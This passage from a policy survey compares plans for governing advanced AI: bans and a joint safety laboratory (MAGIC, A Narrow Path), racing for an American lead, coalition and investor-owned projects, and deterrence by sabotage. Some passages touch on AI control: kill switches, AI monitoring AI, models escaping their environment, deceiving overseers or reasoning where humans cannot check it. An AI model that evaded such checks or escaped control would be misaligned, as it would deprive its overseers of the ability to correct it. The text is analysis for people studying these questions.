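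The MAGIC paper names two candidates for a safer design. "Cognitive emulation", a research programme of Conjecture, where Miotti then worked, tries to imitate human reasoning closely enough to make a system's limits predictable. The "open agency" approach separates a system's model of the world from the parts that plan and act. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for such designs, but offers people as proof that human-level systems needn't cause extinction on their own. The example is valid but limited, because nobody can copy a person a million times or run one at a hundred times normal speed, and a superintelligence would be far beyond human level.

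### The weaknesses the authors concede

The proposal depends on compute being a good measure of how powerful a model is. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, and every design needs them. But Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that algorithms are getting more efficient, so smaller training runs will eventually produce dangerous models. They propose lowering the limit, though they concede that a compute limit might one day become unworkable. Lowering it would work for a while, but a lower limit covers more ordinary computing and gives governments more people to watch.

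Safer designs also cost more to develop or perform worse, which researchers call a "safety tax". The authors admit that safe systems would lose to unsafe ones in an open market, and they use this to argue for the ban. Without it, they say, nobody would buy the safer product for long enough to let it improve. They compare this with unleaded petrol, which was less competitive than leaded petrol until governments phased out the leaded kind, and which later outperformed it. The comparison is weaker because nobody yet has an AI equivalent of unleaded petrol, even one that performs poorly.

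Safety research can itself be dangerous. Suppose MAGIC's scientists found a way to get the same performance from a smaller black-box model, leaving less of the system that humans can't understand. If the method leaked, other developers could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. The MAGIC paper therefore proposes that the lab vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

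That caution conflicts with the promise to include everybody. Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the ban but only a few people see the most advanced research. They would choose those people for their expertise and security record, with a mix of nationalities where possible. Small countries might well accept this in return for safety and a share of the profits. But neither the United States nor China is likely to accept being left out of that group, and secrets become harder to keep with each rival government that has people in it.

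The paper also concedes that a single laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different ideas. It suggests a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but this would make security and control harder.

The MAGIC paper does not address whether governments would agree to its plan, and only sketches a route to it. The United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development would first impose moratoriums at home. Those moratoriums would become the basis for a treaty creating MAGIC.

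### Proof of safety and a kill switch

Miotti and Wasil developed the sketch into a programme. They mainly criticised responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies voluntarily promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities appear. They objected that these policies treat a model as safe until an auditor shows otherwise. Auditors have no complete list of dangers to test for, and nobody knows how to neutralise a dangerous model after finding one. A company may also drop its policy if it thinks a competitor is behaving worse.

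They would make the developer prove safety before training starts. For example, a company might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model can't deceive people on its own initiative, and that tricking it into breaking its rules would cost more than $100,000. They also want regulators to set a numerical limit on risk, as American nuclear regulators do when they limit the added cancer risk for people living near a reactor to 0.1%.

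Miotti and Wasil then admit that AI experts don't know how to provide such proof. They don't point out that if no company can provide it, none can train a model in the middle band, so the ban in practice starts at the danger threshold. The nuclear comparison has a similar problem, because engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from long records of how pumps and valves fail, and no such records exist for superintelligence.

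MAGIC would also run a "kill switch", with people to detect an emergency, a way to alert officials quickly, and the power to stop training runs or withdraw models from use. Governments would practise using it, and in one suggested drill officials would work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The kill switch is similar to the Off Switch that MIRI proposed in 2025, except that Miotti and Wasil wanted theirs alongside an immediate ban.

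Miotti and Wasil's timetable was very optimistic. One country would adopt a compute limit and a kill switch, then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit within six months. Most of the major AI powers would sign within a year, but the year passed without a treaty. Under the plan, countries that joined would get technical help from MAGIC, while those that refused would face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips. Miotti and Wasil had a draft ready, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), with principles borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

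As a sign of public support, they cited a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 78% of British respondents backed a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. The poll is weak evidence of support for MAGIC, because a watchdog is far more limited than a monopoly.

### *A Narrow Path*: the ban comes first

*A Narrow Path* assumes there is a danger of extinction and describes what would remove it for at least 20 years. The plan has three phases, which are Phase 0 (Safety), Phase 1 (Stability) and Phase 2 (Flourishing).

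In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws and create institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people can't control. A Narrow Path sets four conditions for safety, which ControlAI's brief for American lawmakers lists as prohibitions. Nobody may build AI that surpasses human intelligence at general tasks, or "unbounded" AI, meaning a system whose dangerous abilities its developers can't predict and limit. AI systems must not break out of their assigned environment, and a regulator could forbid access to outside networks even when the developer had authorised it. AI systems also must not improve or develop other AI systems.

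The last of these rules, which forbids using one AI system to build or improve another, drew the most argument when ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* on a discussion forum. One commenter thought it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the rule leaves alone software that people write and covers only "found systems", which come out of mathematical optimisation. It said these were a very small share of AI activity. A further comment objected that nearly every useful AI system today is a found system, including ChatGPT. The definition does take in almost all modern AI, but the rule restricts only one use of it, which most users never attempt. AI companies do it constantly, and the rule is meant to stop them.

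Licences would enforce the prohibitions. In ControlAI's template for any country, a national regulator runs a three-tiered licensing system and checks that models are safe before, during and after development. ControlAI's British version applies to companies whose models pass certain compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks". The benchmarks are an important addition to MAGIC's single compute limit. By October 2024 Miotti was calling compute a useful proxy that policymakers shouldn't rely on alone. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti mentioned two sources of progress that a limit on training compute would miss. Better training recipes get more from the same compute, and OpenAI's new o1 model gained ability by doing more calculation while answering questions.

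The plan relies on compute providers and developers to shut down a model in an emergency. Another reader of the announcement worried that a company would hesitate because a shutdown would cost it money, and wanted the regulator to control the shutdown instead. The same reader then concluded that relying on companies was meant as a stopgap until hardware controls become common.

In Phase 1 of A Narrow Path, international institutions would keep the bans from collapsing under rivalry between states and would deal with rogue developers. The joint laboratory, GUARD, is part of this international system. One commenter compared the plan to a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with a ban on competitors and more concern for long-term stability. The commenter suggested letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, which might win over the industry and speed up the work. But having customers to please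 would also put the laboratory under the commercial pressure that the ban is supposed to remove.

In Phase 2, once rogue superintelligence is under control and a stable system is in place, researchers would build a science of intelligence. Miotti compares the field today to the study of heat before thermometers. Developers know that more compute makes a model more capable, but they can't say beforehand at what point it will write code as well as a professional or become good at manipulating people. A proper science would let them predict a system's abilities before building it. Engineers could then build what A Narrow Path calls transformative AI, which Miotti explicitly distinguishes from superintelligence. It would bring large economic and scientific gains while remaining a tool under human control.

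The 20-year figure is based mostly on how slowly governments work. Miotti thinks that states in a great hurry could pass the laws, agree on the institutions and lay the scientific foundations sooner, but wants a margin because big projects overrun. Miotti says people who know how long institutions take to build tend to find 20 years too short. The scientific part of the estimate is the least supported, since nobody knows how long a science of intelligence would take. Miotti agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the ban should last until researchers solve the problem, and that 20 years gives people a number to unite around.

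Miotti expects that, at current rates, AI would automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence, and that work and education would look completely different within five to ten years. People would therefore give up less under a ban, but the ban would also be harder to define. A government that let AI do most jobs but not AI research would have to decide which software engineering tasks count as AI research.

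The interviewer also raised the worry that any body strong enough to enforce such a ban would be authoritarian. Miotti answered that people can't build nuclear weapons in their back gardens either, and that this has nothing to do with totalitarianism. His reply is fair while the rules apply to a few dozen giant data centres, but it gets weaker if better algorithms mean the limit must be lowered to cover hardware that universities and ordinary companies own.

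One reader checked the factual claims in the introduction to *A Narrow Path* and judged that about half had proper support. For instance, *A Narrow Path* cites an article whose writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test as evidence that people can create AI that rivals humanity. The reader thought this claim was probably true anyway. The weak support doesn't hurt the plan much, since the plan takes the danger as given, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the danger.

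### What each laboratory may build

The two documents combine the same ingredients in a different order, and they set different limits on what people may eventually build.

| | MAGIC | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Start of joint research | Together with the worldwide ban | After national bans, as part of the international system |
| What people may build | Increasingly capable general-purpose AI, with no stated ceiling | Transformative AI under human control, but not superintelligence |
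| Evidence of safety | Proof that a system is safe before the laboratory builds a more capable one | A science that predicts a system's abilities before anyone builds it |
| Length of the ban | Indefinite | At least 20 years without superintelligence |

Hausenloy and colleagues would let the laboratory's progress depend on its results. In principle, the laboratory could reach superintelligence in a few years if every proof of safety came easily. Miotti and Wasil add that the evidence must convince world leaders as well as the laboratory's researchers. Under *A Narrow Path*, even a brilliant result in the third year would not be enough to proceed to superintelligence, because the international system has to be stable before the last phase begins. A fixed period protects against scientists fooling themselves and governments pressuring them for good news. But if alignment turned out to be easy,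 the world would wait many years unnecessarily.

The standard of evidence also changed. MAGIC's scientists would have to prove each system safe, while *A Narrow Path* first calls for a general theory that predicts what a system will be able to do. Prediction is a more modest goal than proof, and researchers could test their progress towards it by forecasting a new model's abilities and then checking the forecast. But a developer might know exactly how capable a system will be and still not know what it will try to do, so the plan also calls for AI that engineers design to be safe from the start.

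Both documents assume that nobody can control a superintelligence built with present methods, but that different methods might succeed. Miotti compares today's standard technique, in which people reward a model for answers they like, to using treats and a stick to train an animal one doesn't understand. The animal learns to behave well in front of the trainer, but the trainer doesn't know what it will do elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues call safer designs only a theoretical possibility, but they evidently find it promising enough to build an institution around.

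This is more hopeful than MIRI's view that a moratorium might have to last for decades or centuries. The difference matters little for the next 20 years, because Miotti and MIRI both want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They differ more over whether to plan a joint laboratory now. Some critics think exempting any laboratory defeats the ban, since an uncontrollable AI is just as dangerous if an international body builds it.

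### ControlAI after 2024

ControlAI's campaign no longer includes the laboratory. The organisation's Direct Institutional Plan concentrates on Phase 0, although its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the US government, still described *A Narrow Path* as its comprehensive policy proposal. Under the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI designs policies against superintelligence, then tries to persuade everyone with influence over them, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists. The policies are a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, a duty to show before running a system that it won't use forbidden abilities, and licences for advanced development. Countries would adopt these policies at home and build pressure for a treaty.

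This makes sense as a way to campaign, because a member of parliament can vote for a national ban but can't do much about a multinational laboratory. In a pilot lasting less than three months, more than 20 British parliamentarians, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed, publicly supported the campaign. The House of Lords then held two debates in January 2026. In March, a cross-party amendment in the House of Commons proposed letting a minister order data centres to shut down in a catastrophic emergency.

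ControlAI also drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in parliament. Out-Law News notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills of this type very rarely become law because parliament gives them little time.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the recruitment of parliamentarians with eight other British campaigns. It rated further funding as likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously. This is useful evidence that ControlAI is good at winning supporters, but recruitment figures don't show whether the bans would work or whether other countries would follow.

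In a 2026 essay, Miotti returns to the international level and calls for a treaty, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is nearly the same as MIRI's claim that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, and both arguments work only if governments believe them.

ControlAI has also become more specific about what it wants to ban. It would prohibit superintelligence and its precursors directly. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a domestic ban on new data centres and calls it unilateral disarmament. It argues that companies could build abroad or find better algorithms, and that Chinese firms such as Alibaba, which openly pursues superintelligence, would carry on.

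In 2023 Miotti and his co-authors proposed restricting compute because officials could measure it. A ban on superintelligence is harder to evade by moving a data centre or improving an algorithm, but officials need some way to tell which systems are getting close. Miotti thought in 2024 that nobody could yet measure intelligence, and *A Narrow Path* leaves the science of measuring it to the plan's last phase, though regulators would need at least a rough version in the first.

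## Building AGI first: national projects and coalition projects

A ban appeals most to people who think nobody could control superintelligence. Other writers expect someone to build it despite any treaty, and think a careful builder could control it. They want a democracy, or a group of democracies, to build it first. They disagree about whether the United States should build it alone, build it with allies who also get votes, or leave it to companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy.

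### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay on China, he imagines billions of automated scientists squeezing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but lost a 100-hour ground war to a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even defeat a nuclear power, because better sensors could find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

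Aschenbrenner expects China to compete in earnest once its leaders grasp this. By 2024 China could make chips good enough for large training runs, at a somewhat higher cost. It had also added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American companies had better algorithms, but he thinks their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms.

He fears a Chinese victory in large part because it could lock in a dictatorship. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient robots and use near-perfect lie detectors to find disloyal citizens, which would remove almost every way that dictatorships have ended.

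Aschenbrenner thinks a lead would also give the United States time for safety. With a two-year lead, it could use some of that time, for example, to stop for six months at a critical point or to move computers from building stronger systems to alignment research. He thinks it would rush through the intelligence explosion if it were only two months ahead, for fear of being overtaken.

*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* adds another safety reason for preferring an American lead. It notes that most work on misalignment has come from the West, and that because the United States started ahead, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow and both countries would race recklessly.

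The size of the US lead over China is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, says the US has ten times China's computing power and estimates that this gives it a lead of one or two years. The lead of about six months that Scher and colleagues estimated is in the models themselves rather than in computing power. A six-month lead would be just long enough to cover the delay that Aschenbrenner gives as an example.

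Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the superpowers could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building some more would gain little. A country that cheated on an AI treaty and got a few months ahead might win outright. Aschenbrenner would therefore negotiate only after an American victory looked certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and in return China would accept limits on dangerous AI. But China would have to trust that promise even though the United States would soon be able to break it without consequences.

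In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will run the effort to build AGI. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and democracies to form a coalition. He doubts that a start-up could keep out determined spies or provide a sane chain of command.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote the recommendation but note that it had not yet changed policy much. Most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which the US can pursue without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

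### Solving alignment along the way

The case for racing fails if the winner can't control what it builds. Aschenbrenner worked on this problem at OpenAI, and in *IIIc. Superalignment* he calls it unsolved but solvable. The standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers people like, so it stops working when people can't judge the answers. If an AI writes a million lines of code in a language it just invented, a human rater can't tell whether the code contains a back door.

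Aschenbrenner would start by aligning systems only somewhat smarter than people. AI assistants could point out suspicious lines in another system's code, so that a person would only have to check those. Researchers could also study whether a model that learns honesty on easy questions stays honest on questions whose answers nobody can check. Aschenbrenner helped with an experiment on this at OpenAI, in which a small model supervised a larger one, much as people would have to supervise a superintelligence. The larger model generalised well enough from its training to close some of the gap between them. Other safeguards include reading a model's written reasoning and searching its internal workings for signs of lying.

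Once people trusted these systems, millions of copies would work on aligning the next generation. Companies would give this work a large share of their compute, keep the systems on isolated computers, and have AI monitor other AI.

He thinks the first part has a "pretty reasonable shot" of mostly working. The second part frightens him, because AI could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in under a year. By then the systems probably wouldn't reason in English, so people would lose one of the easiest ways to check them. He still opposes a pause, even though he also says that no company had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety and that the world was relying far too much on luck.

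The plan depends on a period in which AI is capable enough to help solve alignment and people can still check its work. Pessimists doubt that such a period exists, arguing that solving alignment would take an AI smarter than human geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI until alignment is solved. Others think much less capable systems would be enough.

Even if the period exists, it could be very short. *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers some reassurance by arguing that AI companies face similar problems when they check other kinds of automated research, so they have a commercial reason to solve them. But the essay warns that AI might become useful across the sciences only late in an intelligence explosion, after most of the time for alignment work has passed.

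Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on how much work will be left when AI can help. A two-year lead is valuable if a few months of work remain, but not if MIRI is right that the work could take decades.

### What a national project would have to get right

Barnett and Scher gave the national project the worst ratings of their four scenarios. They list six things it must do: keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war, avoid misalignment, turn its technical success into a decisive strategic advantage, and prevent a power grab by the people in charge. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the project would have about a 26% chance of achieving all six.

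The chances aren't really independent, and some of the tasks conflict. Corin Katzke, who also co-wrote Convergence Analysis's comparison, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford show this by accepting the racers' premises. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, gambling that the United States wouldn't answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. Better security doesn't remove this danger, because governments that can't keep up by stealing the project's work have more reason to use force.

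Katzke and Futerman find three ways around the problem, none of them attractive. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing to build it and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it would need so many chips and so much electricity. Or China might expect to win and therefore see no need to attack, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

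This is a strong argument that a race creates a motive for war, though it doesn't show how often governments would act on it. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly started direct military conflicts, but people playing a game risk much less than presidents do. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous" early on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on Katzke and Futerman's paper and argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

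They take no position on how hard alignment is, but they point out that a system able to defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. They add that a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, because slow progress would give other countries time to copy the work or interfere. Fast progress also leaves the least time to check that each new system is safe.

A successful project could still destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. The few officials or executives in control of a superintelligence would have far more power than the courts, Congress and everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner hopes the American system of checks and balances would restrain them. Katzke and Futerman doubt the system could survive such a large imbalance of power, especially if the project worked fast and in secret.

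Their criticism applies only to a race for superintelligence. A country that wants AGI mainly for its economy could benefit by spreading the technology through its industries, even if another country built it first.

### The payoffs from racing

Katzke and Futerman see the AGI race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, and race only if the other races. Many people accept that the race is dangerous but think it inevitable because they see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

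In the paper's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table makes sense only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same.

But the answer depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it is 9 instead of 2, a country needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will cooperate. If it is above 10, the country should race even against a rival it trusts completely, which turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Alignment difficulty matters because a government that expects to control what it builds gains much more from winning alone.

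Katzke and Futerman also explain how a government could knowingly risk extinction. Suppose American leaders believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. If they don't, they believe there is a 20% chance that China will, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. Leaders who consider those two outcomes equally bad will choose to build. If inspections lowered the 20% to below 10%, they would choose not to.

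An article on the legal site Lawfare and Aschenbrenner draw opposite lessons from a close race. The article argues that if China has caught up with the United States, the two countries should race less and cooperate more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

A forum writer judged racing more favourably, using a Monte Carlo model, which draws uncertain quantities at random many times and averages the results. The writer gave extinction a value of 0 and a world with a successful joint project a value of 1, then made rough guesses for the rest.

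| Outcome | Average chance of catastrophe | Average value without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The United States wins a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| The United States abstains and China builds AI | 15% | 0.85 |
| A joint project builds AI without time pressure | 2% | 1.00 |

Racing scored 0.754 on average and abstaining scored 0.722. In a third option, the United States abstains while trying to persuade China to join a joint project. This scored 0.748 with a 10% chance of success and 0.774 with a 20% chance. It breaks even with racing at about 12 or 13%, but the writer concluded that a 20% chance was enough because 20% was the next figure the writer tried.

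Small changes to the guesses reverse the main result. If the chance of catastrophe when the United States wins a race rises from 10% to 17%, abstaining scores higher than racing. The writer chose fairly low risks to suit a typical reader, but personally put the risk at around 60% with a race and 45% without one. If those figures are used for both countries, abstaining scores roughly 0.47 and racing 0.35.

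Commenters also disputed the structure of the model. One doubted that China would always build AGI first if the United States stopped racing, since China might slow down too. Another said that advocates of a joint project needn't ask any country to stop alone, because a country can offer a treaty and keep racing until its rival signs. A country with that policy largely avoids having to choose between racing and cooperating. The discussion also raised a more general problem, which is that slight changes in the payoffs can drastically change the outcome of a game between countries.

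The model is still useful because people who use it have to state how much worse they think a Chinese victory would be. It supports racing only very weakly, even given its author's own beliefs.

### A coalition with a monopoly

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a joint project that would proceed less cautiously than MAGIC and build AGI soon, then superintelligence. MacAskill presents the proposal as work in progress and ranks political feasibility first among its aims. The second aim is at least a short monopoly on AGI, mainly so that the project can slow down during the intelligence explosion. The third is to ensure that no single country controls superintelligence.

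The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. Other countries could buy in later. The founders would invite China, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to accept.

Members would agree to get the project's approval before training models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MAGIC proposal. Inspectors would also check that the models couldn't do much AI research. Countries outside the project that kept to the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

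The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

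The two-thirds vote requirement might not restrain the United States much. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and votes were divided in proportion to the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The founders' separate agreement would then be the only real check. A treaty could prevent this by capping the American vote at 52%.

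MacAskill adds physical safeguards against a takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt its models and divide the key so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders cooperated. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might reject the kill switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

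This project would speed AI up before slowing it down. It would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. MacAskill accepts the earlier arrival of AGI because the developer would have a larger lead and more freedom to pause. He also thinks extra time is more useful once AI can do research, since far more work could then go into safety. Like Aschenbrenner's plan, this depends on people being able to trust or control the first AIs that do research.

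The United States might join a coalition project to share the cost, attract foreign scientists and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also press it to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or to supply China. MacAskill admits that such threats seem far-fetched today but expects governments to behave differently if they believe superintelligence is near. The choice is easier for the allies, because an American project without them would leave them almost powerless.

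The design reduces the danger of an American dictatorship more than the danger of war. China could join only as a junior partner in a project that the United States mostly controlled. MacAskill accepts that a UN-run project would be more likely to include China, but considers it less feasible and dislikes the concessions it would make to authoritarian governments.

### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

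MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite communications network. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar prefer it to the Manhattan Project and CERN because they think AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, sees superintelligence above all as a weapon.

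In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a fourth model and compares it with the other three. One or more private companies would build AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Part of the model's appeal is that it is close to the present arrangement.

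| Model | Owners | Bostrom's main reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Excludes most of the world, gives rivals more reason to compete, and could concentrate power |
| CERN | Several governments | Slow to set up, perhaps slow to work, and hard to protect from spies |
| Intelsat | Several governments, with votes roughly matching investment | Needs a treaty and public money, and leaves out private investors |
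| Open Global Investment | Private and public shareholders worldwide | The host might seize it or restrict its products, and poor people would own little |

Bostrom argues that even a very unequal stock market would spread ownership more widely than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything). He estimates the coefficient for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal share in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people.

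That is a good argument against the view that nationalisation is obviously fairer. It applies less to control, because Bostrom allows some shares to carry 1,000 votes and others only one, so a small group could hold most of the votes while millions of people shared the profits.

Bostrom hopes that rich and influential investors in many countries would defend the company against seizure. Foreign governments that owned shares might also feel less need to build a rival or sabotage the company. He concedes that this wouldn't currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects. *Open global investment comparisons and criticisms* sorts the objections into claims that the model won't work, that it won't do enough, and that it will have bad side effects. Bostrom replies that people should compare the model with other plans that have a realistic chance, including doing nothing.

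He grants that a CERN for AGI might be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers than a national project. He adds that an Intelsat for AGI might seem more legitimate than an American company and could make it easier for other countries to protect their profits from American taxes.

None of the models creates a monopoly by itself. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up a rival network, Intersputnik. That is awkward for MacAskill because Forethought's plan relies on a monopoly to make time for safety. The ban on other large training runs would have to create the monopoly that Intelsat never had. Bostrom suggests that if countries became willing to close their own projects, they might do so for an American company as readily as for a joint one. He admits they might not, and China has obvious reasons to prefer an organisation it helps to run.

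### Power, and a short time for alignment

Concern about power explains most of the differences between these plans. Aschenbrenner writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk", and worries more about new weapons, war and authoritarian rule. Bostrom mostly asks who would own AGI and whether a government could seize it. MacAskill is a partial exception, and ranks giving the developer time to slow down above preventing control by one country. But the first advantage MacAskill lists for a coalition over an American project is a lower risk of dictatorship.

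All three also expect fairly short delays to be useful. Aschenbrenner's examples are a six-month pause and a two-year lead. MacAskill says the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Bostrom wants a leading developer to have time to test extra safeguards, and doesn't try to settle whether anyone should build AGI at all. In a forum discussion, he thought people were more likely to align AI than to shut it down.

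In the same discussion, Bostrom argued that AGI could greatly lengthen the expected lives of people alive today, even if the chance of alignment were quite small, because they have at most some decades left without it and might live enormously longer with aligned AGI. A critic replied that even odds of 99 to 1 in favour wouldn't justify risking everyone's life without their consent, or humanity's whole future. Better information about alignment wouldn't fully settle the argument, since the two sides also disagree about what counts as a loss.

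A coalition with a monopoly is most useful if alignment is hard enough to require a pause but easy enough that a short one would work. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan, partly because companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons, in which case nobody would need a monopoly in order to slow down. If alignment takes decades, the coalition would have to extend its pause into something much closer to MIRI's halt.

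### State control without a national project

The United States has created neither a national AGI project like the Manhattan Project nor an international one like Intelsat. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, finds that by May 2026 the leading companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed the coalition he expected. Export controls were also loosened, contrary to his prediction that the government would tighten security. His forecasts about computing and energy were more accurate.

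The government has also extended its control through a June 2026 executive order on early government access to new frontier models, and officials have used export controls to restrict model releases. These measures let the state influence when a model reaches the public and who may use it, but private companies still own the models, pay for them and compete to build better ones.

That puts American practice between MIRI's Light-Touch scenario and a national project. This practice does little to slow an intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model for AI research without releasing it. It also gives the United States no lead to use for safety work unless the companies agree to slow down together.

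The closest match is the regulatory half of Bostrom's proposal, in which companies build AI and the host government can block dangerous products. The other half is a believable promise to shareholders around the world that the government won't take the benefits for itself. A foreign investor who has watched officials apply export controls to finished models has good reason to question such a promise.

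## Deterrence by sabotage: Superintelligence Strategy

Katzke and Futerman warned that China or Russia might attack an American superintelligence project before it finished, and they counted this as a reason not to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues build a policy on the same threat. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, they argue, no government will get far with one. (Katzke contributed to their draft, so the overlap isn't a coincidence.)

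### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismiss three other strategies in about a page.

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a hands-off strategy, which would mean no testing requirements for AI companies, no export controls on chips, and open release of the best American models. Supporters of that strategy believe AI helps defenders more than attackers, so it does little harm if China or terrorists have it too. The paper argues that attackers have the advantage in the areas that matter most. An engineered pathogen can spread while researchers are still working on a cure, and power grids and water systems often run software that nobody has updated for years.

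Superintelligence Strategy rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which the great powers would promise to stop if a model showed some dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking. It objects that armed forces would want the ability and that each side would suspect the other of cheating. These objections work well against an unenforced promise, but MIRI and ControlAI both want enforcement. The paper also claims that nobody has a way to verify a treaty, but the source it cites for this, a 2024 work by Akash Wasil and others, is about methods of verification. A few pages later, the paper itself recommends inspections.

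"Superintelligence Strategy" spends longest on monopoly, meaning an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The project would occupy a desert compound full of chips that the government had redirected from companies. Satellites could watch it, missiles could reach it, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The possible outcomes in the paper's diagram are escalation, the defeat of one country, and the death of everybody, and the paper describes extreme escalation as the typical result. Extreme escalation could happen even if the Americans kept control of their AI and got no new weapon from it, because China would still have seen the attempt.

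"Superintelligence Strategy" devotes one sentence to a multinational consortium, which it describes as a "less-cited variant" of monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and say policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project. They don't explain why a consortium would fail, and its unpopularity is a weak reason to pass over it, since the paper's own proposal was new.

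### How the standoff works

If an American project were about to hand all of its AI research over to AI systems, Chinese leaders would have a reason to stop it whether alignment is easy or hard. The Americans might succeed but lose control of the result, which would endanger China along with everyone else. If they kept control, China would survive only as long as the United States allowed it to. American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

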